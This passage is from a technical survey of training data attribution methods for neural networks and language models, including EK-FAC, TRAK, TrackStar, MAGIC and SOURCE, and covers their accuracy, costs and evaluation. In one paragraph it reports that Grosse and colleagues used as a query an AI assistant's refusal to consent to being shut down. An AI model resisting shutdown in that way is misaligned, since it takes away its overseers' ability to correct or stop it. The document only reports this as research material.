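Random labels are needed because they make the average equal the Gauss-Newton Hessian for the usual classification losses. The true labels would instead give the empirical Fisher matrix, which Grosse and colleagues describe as having less favourable properties. The last step gives the exact inverse of the approximate block, and the first three steps need doing only once per model.

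K-FAC's independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and that a and g are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the rest. The curvature, which is the average of a²g², is then 8. If g is instead 2 exactly when a is 0, the curvature is 0. K-FAC estimates it as 4 in both cases, because it multiplies A by S, and each of them is 2.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) fixes this part of the error. Pairing an eigenvector of A with one of S gives a direction in weight space, and K-FAC takes the product of their eigenvalues as the curvature along it. EK-FAC keeps these directions but instead measures the average squared gradient along each one. The example has only one direction, so EK-FAC gives the correct values, 8 and 0. In a real layer, it still ignores correlations between the directions. Damping is easy to include because it only adds λ to each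 measured value.

The two sets of eigenvectors and the measured values take up three times as much memory as the weights for a square layer, and 5.25 times as much for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs.

Both methods also assume that the curvature is block-diagonal, setting every entry that links weights in different layers to zero. This ignores the fact that a change in one layer can offset or reinforce a change in another. For example, if a model's output is w₂w₁x and its loss is half the squared error, the entry linking w₁ and w₂ is w₁w₂x².

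### Influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They report that the largest models to which influence functions had previously been applied were image models with 300 million parameters. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. For the largest models, they also split each layer's curvature into smaller blocks to save memory.

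For text, the curvature also depends on how the tokens in a sequence are correlated, because each weight's gradient is a sum over all of them. A 512-token sequence has 512 times the curvature of one token if the tokens' contributions are independent and average zero, and 512² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if tokens were independent, but used the gradient of the full sequence to measure the curvature along each direction, which gives the right scale even when tokens are correlated.

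To check the scores, Grosse and colleagues compared them with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the local change that damped influence scores approximate. On small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both matched it better than a plain dot product of gradients. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster over several queries, because LiSSA has to start again for each one. They did not run this check on the larger models, and they did not compare any of the language models with retraining.

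Because the inverse now took so little compute, most of the computation went into the training gradients. Computing them for the whole training corpus would cost as much as the original training, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would repeat the work for every query. They tried two ways to reduce this computation.

They first filtered the corpus with TF-IDF, a search technique that favours documents sharing rare words with the query, and computed influence only for the 10,000 best matches. Passages related to the query in meaning but not in wording therefore never get an influence score.

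Query batching avoids this bias by computing each training gradient once and comparing it with many queries before discarding it. All the query vectors u have to fit in memory, so Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's part of u to a matrix of rank 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, that reduces 16.8 million numbers to about 262,000. The compression hardly changed the scores, and it let hundreds of queries share one pass over the data. They estimated that for most queries, scanning about 5 million unfiltered sequences would find as many highly influential ones as TF-IDF filtering did, and they scanned at least 10 million. That was a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed sequences with higher scores.

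### Compressing the training gradients

Grosse and colleagues did not store training gradients because reading them from disk would have been slower than recomputing them. Compressing the gradients makes storage practical. *TRAK* multiplies each flattened gradient by a random matrix with k rows, which reduces it to k numbers. Random projections roughly preserve lengths and dot products. The typical error in a dot product is about 1/√k of the product of the two lengths, or 1.6% for k = 4,096. Gradients of unrelated examples are often almost perpendicular, so this error can be larger than the dot product itself.

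The random matrix is also large. For one 4,096 by 4,096 layer and k = 4,096, it would have 6.9 × 10¹⁰ entries and take 275 GB unless the program generated it piece by piece. LoGra avoids this by projecting the layer's inputs and output gradients separately (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *dattri-LLM*). Two 64 by 4,096 matrices reduce a and g to 64 numbers each, and the outer product of the results, summed over tokens, is a 64 by 64 compressed gradient. Together the two matrices have only about 524,000 entries, and the program never has to build the full gradient.

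At that size, a compressed gradient for the 196 attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-7B takes about 3.2 MB, compared with 30 GB for a full gradient. A million compressed gradients take about 3.2 TB, which fits on ordinary disks.

Projection preserves dot products much better than it preserves the effect of the inverse Hessian. Suppose two parameters have curvatures 100 and 1. Ignoring the sign, a gradient of (1, 0) has an influence of 1/100 on itself, and a gradient of (0, 1) has an influence of 1 on itself. If the projection adds the two coordinates, both gradients become 1, the projected curvature is 101, and both influences become about 0.01. Real projections keep thousands of dimensions, but they also mix flat directions with steep ones, and the inverse Hessian gives the flat ones the most weight.

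TrackStar rescales gradients using the optimiser's record of their past sizes, projects them, and estimates curvature with an empirical Fisher matrix (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026, *Bergson*). That matrix mixes the gradients of training examples and queries (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*). TrackStar also scales the gradients to unit length, as *Under the Influence* does, so that a few very large ones do not dominate the ranking. The resulting score is a cosine similarity, so it can rank examples but no longer predicts how much the loss would change.

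An analyst can reuse a store of compressed gradients for any later query to the same trained model, as long as the query's gradient goes through the same random projection. Each new query requires computing one gradient and searching the store. Further training changes the gradients, so the analyst would have to rebuild the store. Quirke and colleagues' library, Bergson, can also score examples as it reads them and keep only the scores. This needs no compression and little disk space, but new queries require another pass over the data.

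### Whether better curvature gives better scores

Influence scores already differ from the results of retraining for reasons unrelated to the curvature estimate, so a more accurate Hessian might not improve them. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using multilayer perceptrons small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The networks were trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. Measuring the linear datamodeling score (LDS) took about 5,000 training runs per setting.

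More accurate curvature consistently went with a higher LDS. The exact Hessian was at least as good as the Gauss-Newton Hessian, followed by the Gauss-Newton Hessian with separate layers, then EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. The differences grew with depth and shrank as training approached convergence. Hong and colleagues also worked out how much each simplification contributed to the total error in the curvature and to the total loss of LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. For a network with eight hidden layers:

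| Simplification | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Separating the layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The negative share means that the LDS rose slightly at that step. Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of the curvature error and most of the loss in attribution quality. Their figures only partly support this. Dropping the eigenvalue correction usually added more curvature error than any other step, but it accounted for at most 46% of the LDS loss in any setting they report. Early in training, switching to the Gauss-Newton Hessian hardly affected the measured error but caused most of the LDS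 loss. Evidently, a curvature error that is small on average can still lie in directions that matter for attribution.

Unlike most people who use these methods on large models, they used no damping and instead ignored directions with curvature below 10⁻⁴. They also did not test transformers, the type of network behind current language models. When Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC to compressed gradients of GPT-2-type language models, the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve attribution, so they left it out.

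Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data. EK-FAC without compression had an LDS of 0.26, and TrackStar had 0.18. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, had 0.98. A better estimate of the curvature at the final parameters might close the gap between TrackStar and EK-FAC, but most of the gap between these two methods and MAGIC probably comes from their using only the final parameters.

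Liu and colleagues compared the methods on three language models. They trained each model on 512 short passages for 16 updates, then repeated the training 50 times, each time removing a different passage and keeping everything else unchanged. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the actual changes in loss, the time to score 64 queries, and the peak memory, all measured on one B200 GPU with 183 GB of memory.

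| Method and library | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, uncompressed, dattri-LLM | 0.66; 17 s; 30 GB | 0.43; 447 s; 96 GB | 0.40; 3,444 s; 139 GB |
| EK-FAC, compressed, dattri-LLM | 0.70; 15 s; 8 GB | 0.42; 50 s; 47 GB | 0.30; 126 s; 40 GB |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed, Bergson | 0.68; 171 s; 13 GB | 0.43; 4,560 s; 64 GB | Out of memory |
| TrackStar, Bergson | 0.52; 34 s; 8 GB | 0.33; 289 s; 47 GB | 0.37; 368 s; 56 GB |

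Compression barely reduced accuracy on the two smaller models. On OLMo-3, it made EK-FAC 27 times faster but lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.30, which is below TrackStar's. The correlations are higher than Quirke and colleagues' LDS values partly because the test is easier, since two training runs have little time to diverge over sixteen updates in a fixed order.

The choice of loss and the way token scores are combined can matter more than the Hessian estimate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and checked whether each method ranked the documents that taught a fact above all others. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. It therefore almost vanishes on tokens the model has learned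 well, including those that state the fact. Yu and colleagues used a loss whose gradient lacks this factor, and averaged the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With the same Hessian estimates, the share of correct documents that the methods found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. On one dataset, it rose from 1% to 100% for plain gradient dot products, which use no Hessian. However, a method could do well on this retrieval test without predicting the results of retraining.

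### Software and running costs

Liu and colleagues also measured how far four libraries scale on Qwen models, using four H200 GPUs with 141 GB each. Their own library, dattri-LLM, ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters. LogIX reached 32 billion, Bergson 7 billion and Kronfluence 3 billion. Beyond those sizes, these three either ran out of memory or had no way to split the model across GPUs.

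Much of this difference arises because dattri-LLM and LogIX compressed the curvature factors in this test, while Bergson and Kronfluence kept them at full size. On the 3-billion-parameter model with a batch size of one, EK-FAC needed 91 GB in Bergson and 74 GB in Kronfluence, but 13 GB in dattri-LLM and 8 GB in LogIX. When Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC without compression on a 410-million-parameter model, the times for one query were much closer, at 223 seconds for dattri-LLM, 278 for Bergson and 347 for Kronfluence.

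Scoring the training data remains slow even with compression. In the test on four GPUs, dattri-LLM processed 84 sequences per second with EK-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second on the 110-billion-parameter one. At those rates, scanning 10 million sequences, the minimum that Grosse and colleagues used, would take about 33 hours on the smaller model and three weeks on the larger one.

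## Training randomness and attribution through the training run

Even an exact inverse Hessian describes the loss only around the final parameters. It contains no information about the initial parameters, the order of the batches or the step at which a given example was used, all of which affect the trained model.

### Why the order of the data matters

The earlier one-parameter model, which fits a single value θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, can be trained in a single pass with one example per step. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, each step moves θ halfway towards the current example. Starting from 0, θ goes through 5, 3 and 2.5 and ends at 2.75 if the 10 comes first. If the 10 comes last, θ goes through 0.5, 1.25 and 2.125 and ends at 6.06. Without the 10, both runs would end at 2.125, so the 10 raised the final value by 0.63 in the first run and by 3.94 in the second.

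The influence function gets this comparison backwards, with estimates of 1.81 for the first run and 0.98 for the second. It uses the gradient at the final parameters, which is larger in the first run because that model fits the 10 worse. With many more passes and ever smaller steps, both runs would settle at the mean and the order would stop mattering, but training often ends long before that.

Training in several stages makes the problem worse. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* gives the example of a model that trains on one dataset and then on another. An influence function for the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, but the model may have forgotten part of the first dataset while training on the second.

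### Error that no prediction can remove

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of an attribution method into two parts. Let f be a model's output after retraining on a changed dataset, and f̂ the method's prediction of it. Averaged over random seeds, the squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can reduce the first term, which measures how far the prediction is from the average output of the retrained models. The second term is the variance between training runs on the same data, so no method that uses only the data can reduce it. If retraining gives an output of 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the best prediction is 2, and its mean squared error is still 1.

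This variance also makes the effect of deleting a single example very hard to measure. Suppose deleting an example shifts the average output by 1% of the standard deviation between runs. Measuring that shift to within half its size would take about 80,000 training runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore argue that a poor match with leave-one-out retraining may only reflect noise in the test. This weakens the evidence against influence functions without showing that their scores are right.

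### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as a draw from a distribution over models, and try to predict how removing a training example changes that distribution. They train several models on the full data, shift each one by the estimated effect of removing the example, and compare the outputs before and after the shift.

The comparison can use the mean, the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. These measures can give different results. If a deletion changes the possible outputs from 1 and 3 to 0 and 4, the mean stays at 2 but the variance rises from 1 to 4. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the example with the largest effect on the mean was not the one with the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing the one with the largest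 distance moved the mean only modestly but made the models' predictions differ much more from one another. On MNIST, they identified images whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance between runs, and retraining without those images did reduce it.

The usual linear datamodeling score (LDS) averages outputs over seeds, so it tests only predictions of the mean output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions that test predictions of the variance or the whole distribution. Their demonstrations use small networks.

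### Asking about one particular model

Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting parameters, the batch order and every other random choice. Retraining on the same data then always gives the same model, so the second error term is zero. The question becomes how different data would have changed this specific model, which is what someone investigating a deployed model usually wants to know.

If a method gives the correct answer to this question for every seed, averaging those answers gives the average effect. But the average does not determine the result of any single run.

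### TracIn and SOURCE

We can approach both questions by following an example's effect through training. In stochastic gradient descent with B examples per batch, using example z at step k moves the parameters by −(η/B)∇L(z, θₖ), where η is the learning rate. Each later step multiplies this displacement by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian on that step's batch. In the one-parameter model, if the 10 comes first, it moves θ by 5, and each of the three later steps halves this displacement, leaving 0.625.

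Unrolled differentiation multiplies the displacement by all these matrices. A simple implementation has to store the parameters from every training step. According to the 2024 paper on approximate unrolling, the largest model anyone had applied the exact method to had 300,000 parameters.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which ignores how later steps change the effect of an earlier one. One step on a training example z lowers the loss on a test example t by about η∇L(t, θₖ)·∇L(z, θₖ), and TracIn adds up these products over the steps that used z. The practical version evaluates the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints, and often only for some layers.

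TracIn is easy to implement because it needs no Hessian, but it credits an example with changes that later training may undo. In the one-parameter model, it would count the whole move of 5. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) adds that TracIn's theory assumes one example per batch and no momentum, which is unrealistic for modern training.

SOURCE, the method from the 2024 paper, keeps the later steps but summarises them. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, the effect of an example along a direction with curvature σ is then proportional to its gradient times

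(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, this factor is about 1 for a curvature of 1, the same as the inverse curvature. For a curvature of 0.001, the factor is only about 10, compared with an inverse curvature of 1,000, because the parameters do not move far in such a flat direction in 100 steps.

The factor behaves much like a damped inverse, 1/(σ + λ), with λ = 1/(ηK). An ordinary influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment. The damping λ depends on how long the model trained, so the analyst no longer has to choose it by hand.

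A later segment multiplies the effect by exp(−ηKσ). With the same settings, less than 0.01% of the effect remains along the direction with curvature 1, compared with 99% along the direction with curvature 0.001. SOURCE can therefore handle training in several stages. It predicts an average over batch orders, so it doesn't need a record of exactly when an example was used.

The experiments used six checkpoints, so SOURCE needed about six times as much compute as an influence function with the same EK-FAC approximation. On models with up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially when training had stopped early or had several stages.

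Long training narrows the difference between unrolling and influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, without assuming a convex loss, that if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the parameters approach a local minimum, the unrolled effect approaches the influence function, apart from a component along flat directions. When they trained a network to predict the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two predictions reached about 90% late in training. However, the proof assumes that the effect of reweighting an example stays bounded throughout training, and in some of the experiments below this effect grows enormously.

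### How MAGIC differentiates the whole run

MAGIC gives each training example a weight in the loss and computes the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to all the weights. This derivative is a metagradient, and it is the influence function of the actual training procedure, without the assumption that training ends at an optimum. The calculation works backwards through the run:

1. Train the model with every weight set to 1, recording the batches and some of the intermediate states. A state contains the parameters and any running averages that the optimiser keeps.
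2. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final state.
3. Load the state and batch from the last step. Calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the next state, and multiply this by the gradient from step 2. The result is each example's contribution to the test loss through this training step.
4. Multiply the same gradient by the derivative of the next state with respect to the loaded state. This gives the gradient of the test loss with respect to the loaded state.
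5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier training step, and add up each example's contributions.

If the output of interest is θ itself for the one-parameter model that trained on the 10 first, its gradient with respect to the final θ is 1. Going back through the steps on 3, 2 and 1 halves this gradient three times, to 0.125. At the step on the 10, θ changes by 5 per unit of weight on that example, so the score is 5 × 0.125 = 0.625, the exact effect of skipping the 10. The score is exact because θ depends linearly on the weight of an example that the model trains on once. MAGIC's predictions for deletions in deep networks are still first-order approximations because a deep network's output does not depend linearly on example weights.

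The REPLAY algorithm stores only some of the training states and recomputes the others as needed. The number it stores grows logarithmically with the number of training steps.

### MAGIC's results and costs

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed and batch order. They trained a ResNet-9 on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and predicted its loss on 50 test images. With 1% of the data removed, the LDS was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on about 300,000 examples of instructions and responses. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than random guessing.

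MAGIC's predictions also had the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. The test favours MAGIC because the retrained models follow the same random choices as the run it differentiates, and TRAK and EK-FAC don't use those choices.

The scores become less accurate as more data are removed, because the model moves further from the point where MAGIC took the derivative. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds and 500 test images. The LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

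Each query needs its own backward pass, which takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. For the ResNet-9, this took 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, so a thousand queries would take more than ten days. But retraining once without a particular group of examples shows the effect of removing them on every query. MAGIC is therefore best suited to comparing many possible deletions for a few queries. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced REPLAY, also notes that the calculation lacks the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training.

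Training must also be smooth in the data weights, meaning that a small change in these weights changes the metagradient only slightly. Otherwise, doubling a small weight change may not even roughly double its effect, and no sum of scores can predict the result. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. To smooth the training of the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the optimiser's update. Another solution is to start the attribution after a few hundred training steps, but the scores then omit the effect of the examples used in those steps.

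### Errors that build up over training

The ResNet-9 trained for only 600 steps, in 12 passes with batches of 1,000. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a much longer run, in which a language model with 86 million parameters was trained from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic for 30,518 steps. The metagradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as the calculation went backwards through the run. At 0.5%, it grows by a factor of about 3 × 10³⁸ in 17,800 steps, close to the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. By the end, 45% of the scores had overflowed.

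Capping the metagradient's size prevented the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained models, too few to distinguish it from zero or to rule out a moderate correlation. Adding a larger constant to the optimiser's update did not help either, because the model then failed to learn arithmetic.

MAGIC worked much better over short stretches. Lee and colleagues resumed training a 152-million-parameter model from four checkpoints, for 100 steps each, and attributed only those steps. For each stretch, they retrained 48 times, leaving out 1% of the data each time. The median LDS was 0.99 for three of the stretches and 0.86 for the other, which began just as the model started to solve test problems. Plain gradient products at a single checkpoint, a simpler relative of TracIn, had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 in the stretches where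 Lee and colleagues tested them.

The LDS depends on more than the number of steps. For the smaller model, it fell from at least 0.57 over 100 steps to −0.08 over 400, fewer than the ResNet-9's 600. Smaller batches also seemed to lower the LDS, but Lee and colleagues changed the batch size and the number of steps together in many of these tests.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured two causes of error in other unrolling methods. Most of these methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but engineers usually train large models with AdamW, which uses running averages of past gradients and their squares to set the step for each parameter. Removing an example from one step therefore also changes the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes these effects. To compare it with one for plain gradient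 descent, they removed an example from a single step, continued training with the same batches, and measured the change in loss. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual changes for the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
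| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correct optimiser helped in every case, but correlations often stayed low at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation. Each step adds error, larger steps add more, and the errors accumulate until training ends. On MNIST, scores for examples from the last few steps were nearly perfect at every learning rate tested.

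Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each example's error that requires no retraining. On MNIST, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. An analyst could use it to discard the least reliable scores. They did not test MAGIC, which differentiates the optimiser's actual updates but still makes a first-order approximation.

### Serving many queries with fewer passes

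MAGIC's backward pass can start from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients instead of one query's gradient. Because differentiation is linear, the result is the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. Chen and colleagues use this to estimate scores for many queries from fewer passes. After each backward pass, they run a forward pass through training to measure how strongly each query's scores overlap with that weighted sum. They then approximate each query's scores by the closest combination of the weighted sums computed so far.

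They developed two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE chooses them to minimise the total squared error in reproducing the full table of scores, so queries with large scores dominate. SPELL rescales the queries so that they count equally, as they do in the LDS. With 50 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, MAGE's total error was close to the minimum possible, but its LDS of 0.24 was no better than that of random combinations. The following table gives the LDS of other choices, with 1% of the data removed.

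| Choice of combinations for 500 queries | ResNet-9, 50 passes | ResNet-9, 100 passes | Language model, 50 passes | Language model, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query per pass | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Chosen using the exact scores | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

SPELL is the best practical option here, but it remains far below the 0.91 and 0.995 that MAGIC reaches with all 500 passes. Choosing the combinations more cleverly would gain little, since even those chosen with knowledge of the exact scores do only slightly better than SPELL. The scores of 500 queries differ in too many ways for 50 or 100 combinations to capture. Someone who needs reliable scores for a few particular queries is still better off giving each its own pass.

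### Whether scores carry over to another seed

Scores that are accurate for one training run may be almost unrelated to the scores for another. Lee and colleagues compared the scores of the same blocks of text across different runs of their smaller model. Rank correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.08 between runs with different seeds, and from −0.01 to 0.09 when the batch size, the optimiser or its settings changed. The top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

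In principle, averaging scores over seeds would recover the part that the runs share. Suppose that scores from two seeds have a correlation of 0.05, and that each score is a shared part plus independent noise. Reaching a correlation of 0.9 with the shared part would then require averaging about 80 seeds. If each seed takes 3 to 5 times the compute of a training run, each query would take as much compute as 240 to 400 training runs. A scheme that paid data providers based on scores from a single run could pay them quite differently if the seed changed.

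Patterns across whole categories of data were more stable. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic data came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal descriptions and code. In the runs they compared, worked examples and isolated facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, typically at two to three times their share of the data. Both formats had average scores close to zero because their helpful and harmful blocks largely cancelled out.

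Lee and colleagues removed each category separately to test whether it mattered overall, then trained the larger model for eight passes over the remaining data, with three seeds for each removal. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of data was removed at random. It solved 126 without isolated facts, 139 without code, and 144 without verbal descriptions. This order matches how overrepresented the four formats were among the most helpful blocks, although two orderings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have failed from lack of training on that format as well as lack of training in arithmetic.

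## Whether influence scores find the responsible text in language models

The most direct way to check an influence score is to retrain the model without the high-scoring text. But pretraining a large language model even once takes a lot of compute, and measuring a linear datamodeling score (LDS) can take hundreds of training runs. For large models, researchers have therefore relied on tests that need less compute, and they have mostly reserved retraining for small models and for fine-tuning.

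### Tests that replace retraining

Fact tracing checks whether the training text a method ranks highest states a fact that the model can complete. If the prompt asks which country Carleton College is in, a good result is a sentence that places the college in the USA. The evaluator might count how often such a sentence appears in the top ten. This shows whether the method retrieves relevant text, but treating that text as responsible assumes that the model learned the fact from sentences that state it.

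*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) adds a test called a tail patch. The test trains the final model for one more step on a single top-ranked example and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. The result is the average over the ten highest-ranked examples. A large increase shows that training on the text can still make the correct answer more likely, but not that it did so during the original training. The extra step also has little effect if the model already predicts the sentence almost perfectly, even if the model first learned the fact from it.

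Controlled removal addresses the original question more directly. Researchers delete all text with a chosen property from the corpus and train a second model on the rest. If the second model lacks the corresponding ability, the first one needed the deleted text, and a good attribution method should rank that text highly. This test doesn't show which of the deleted examples mattered most, and it requires training from scratch, so it has been practical only for small models.

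### First results on large models

Grosse and colleagues mostly read the top-ranked text and looked for patterns. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of tokens with the query, including the words "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top results included a science-fiction scene with a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Influence was spread over many sequences, which suggested that typical outputs did not come from memorising a handful of them.

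Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell to nearly zero when the key phrases of a training sequence appeared in the opposite order from the query. For example, a sentence that names a capital before its country might have almost no influence on a query that names the country first. These patterns are plausible, but the researchers had no retrained models to check them against, and a reader can find a theme in many sets of ten passages.

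Chang and colleagues ran a larger test. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text and used 5,415 facts as queries. For each fact, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which an average of 2.5 stated it. BM25, a keyword search that favours rare words as TF-IDF does, was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that stated the fact, but TrackStar did better on the tail-patch test. Many of TrackStar's top results did not contain the fact but mentioned common entities, names or the same type of relation. As models grew and trained on more data, the text ranked as influential more closely matched the text that stated the fact.

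The number of candidates also affected the results. With about 300 distractor sentences per query, as in earlier work, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401, but this fell to 0.001 over all 19.6 million sentences. (The measure is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first, and 0.5 if it always comes second.)

TrackStar's advantage on the tail-patch test did not appear in a different setting. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced whole sentences that it generated. One training step on ten passages changed a sentence's probability by 57% when the passages were those BM25 ranked highest, 8.9% when they were those TrackStar ranked highest, and 8.8% when they were random. This result is not directly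 comparable with the earlier one, because they left out the part of TrackStar that adapts the curvature to the queries and counted decreases in probability as well as increases.

Berdoz and colleagues' own method trains the model briefly towards and away from the generated sentence, then picks the training passages whose loss changes most. It scored 78%, but the tail-patch test behind that score closely resembles the method itself. They also retrained models without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages, and removing the passages their method picked raised the loss most. This is better evidence, but it covers only four generated sentences.

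*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematics problems. It used EK-FAC to rank a sample of 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For the 40 factual questions, the answer appeared among the top 500 documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to the mathematics problems almost never appeared in the top 500, even when the sample contained them. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematics problem usually also influenced answers to others of the same type, and many of them showed how to carry out the procedure, using formulas or code.

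Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn general procedures for reasoning and don't retrieve stored answers. Their evidence depends on the influence scores being accurate. In a separate check, they removed high-influence examples from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random examples or examples chosen by gradient similarity. This supports the method for fine-tuning data, but not necessarily for a document that the model saw once during a long pretraining run.

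Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, finding that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in the approximate inverse Hessian and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. Their main objection, which a better Hessian would not resolve, is that influence functions are defined through changes in a model's parameters, and these need not produce corresponding changes in its behaviour.

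### Removing a property from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues carried out the most systematic removal test so far. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, and trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences containing each of these. The training sets for grammar ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. For facts, they also used a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens.

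The test queries for grammar were pairs of sentences that differ only in the chosen property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. With 1.3 billion tokens or more, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy to around chance or below for every pattern except existential "there" (as in "There are few cars"), which the models still learned easily. For negative polarity items (words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation), accuracy fell from 86% to 54% at the largest size.

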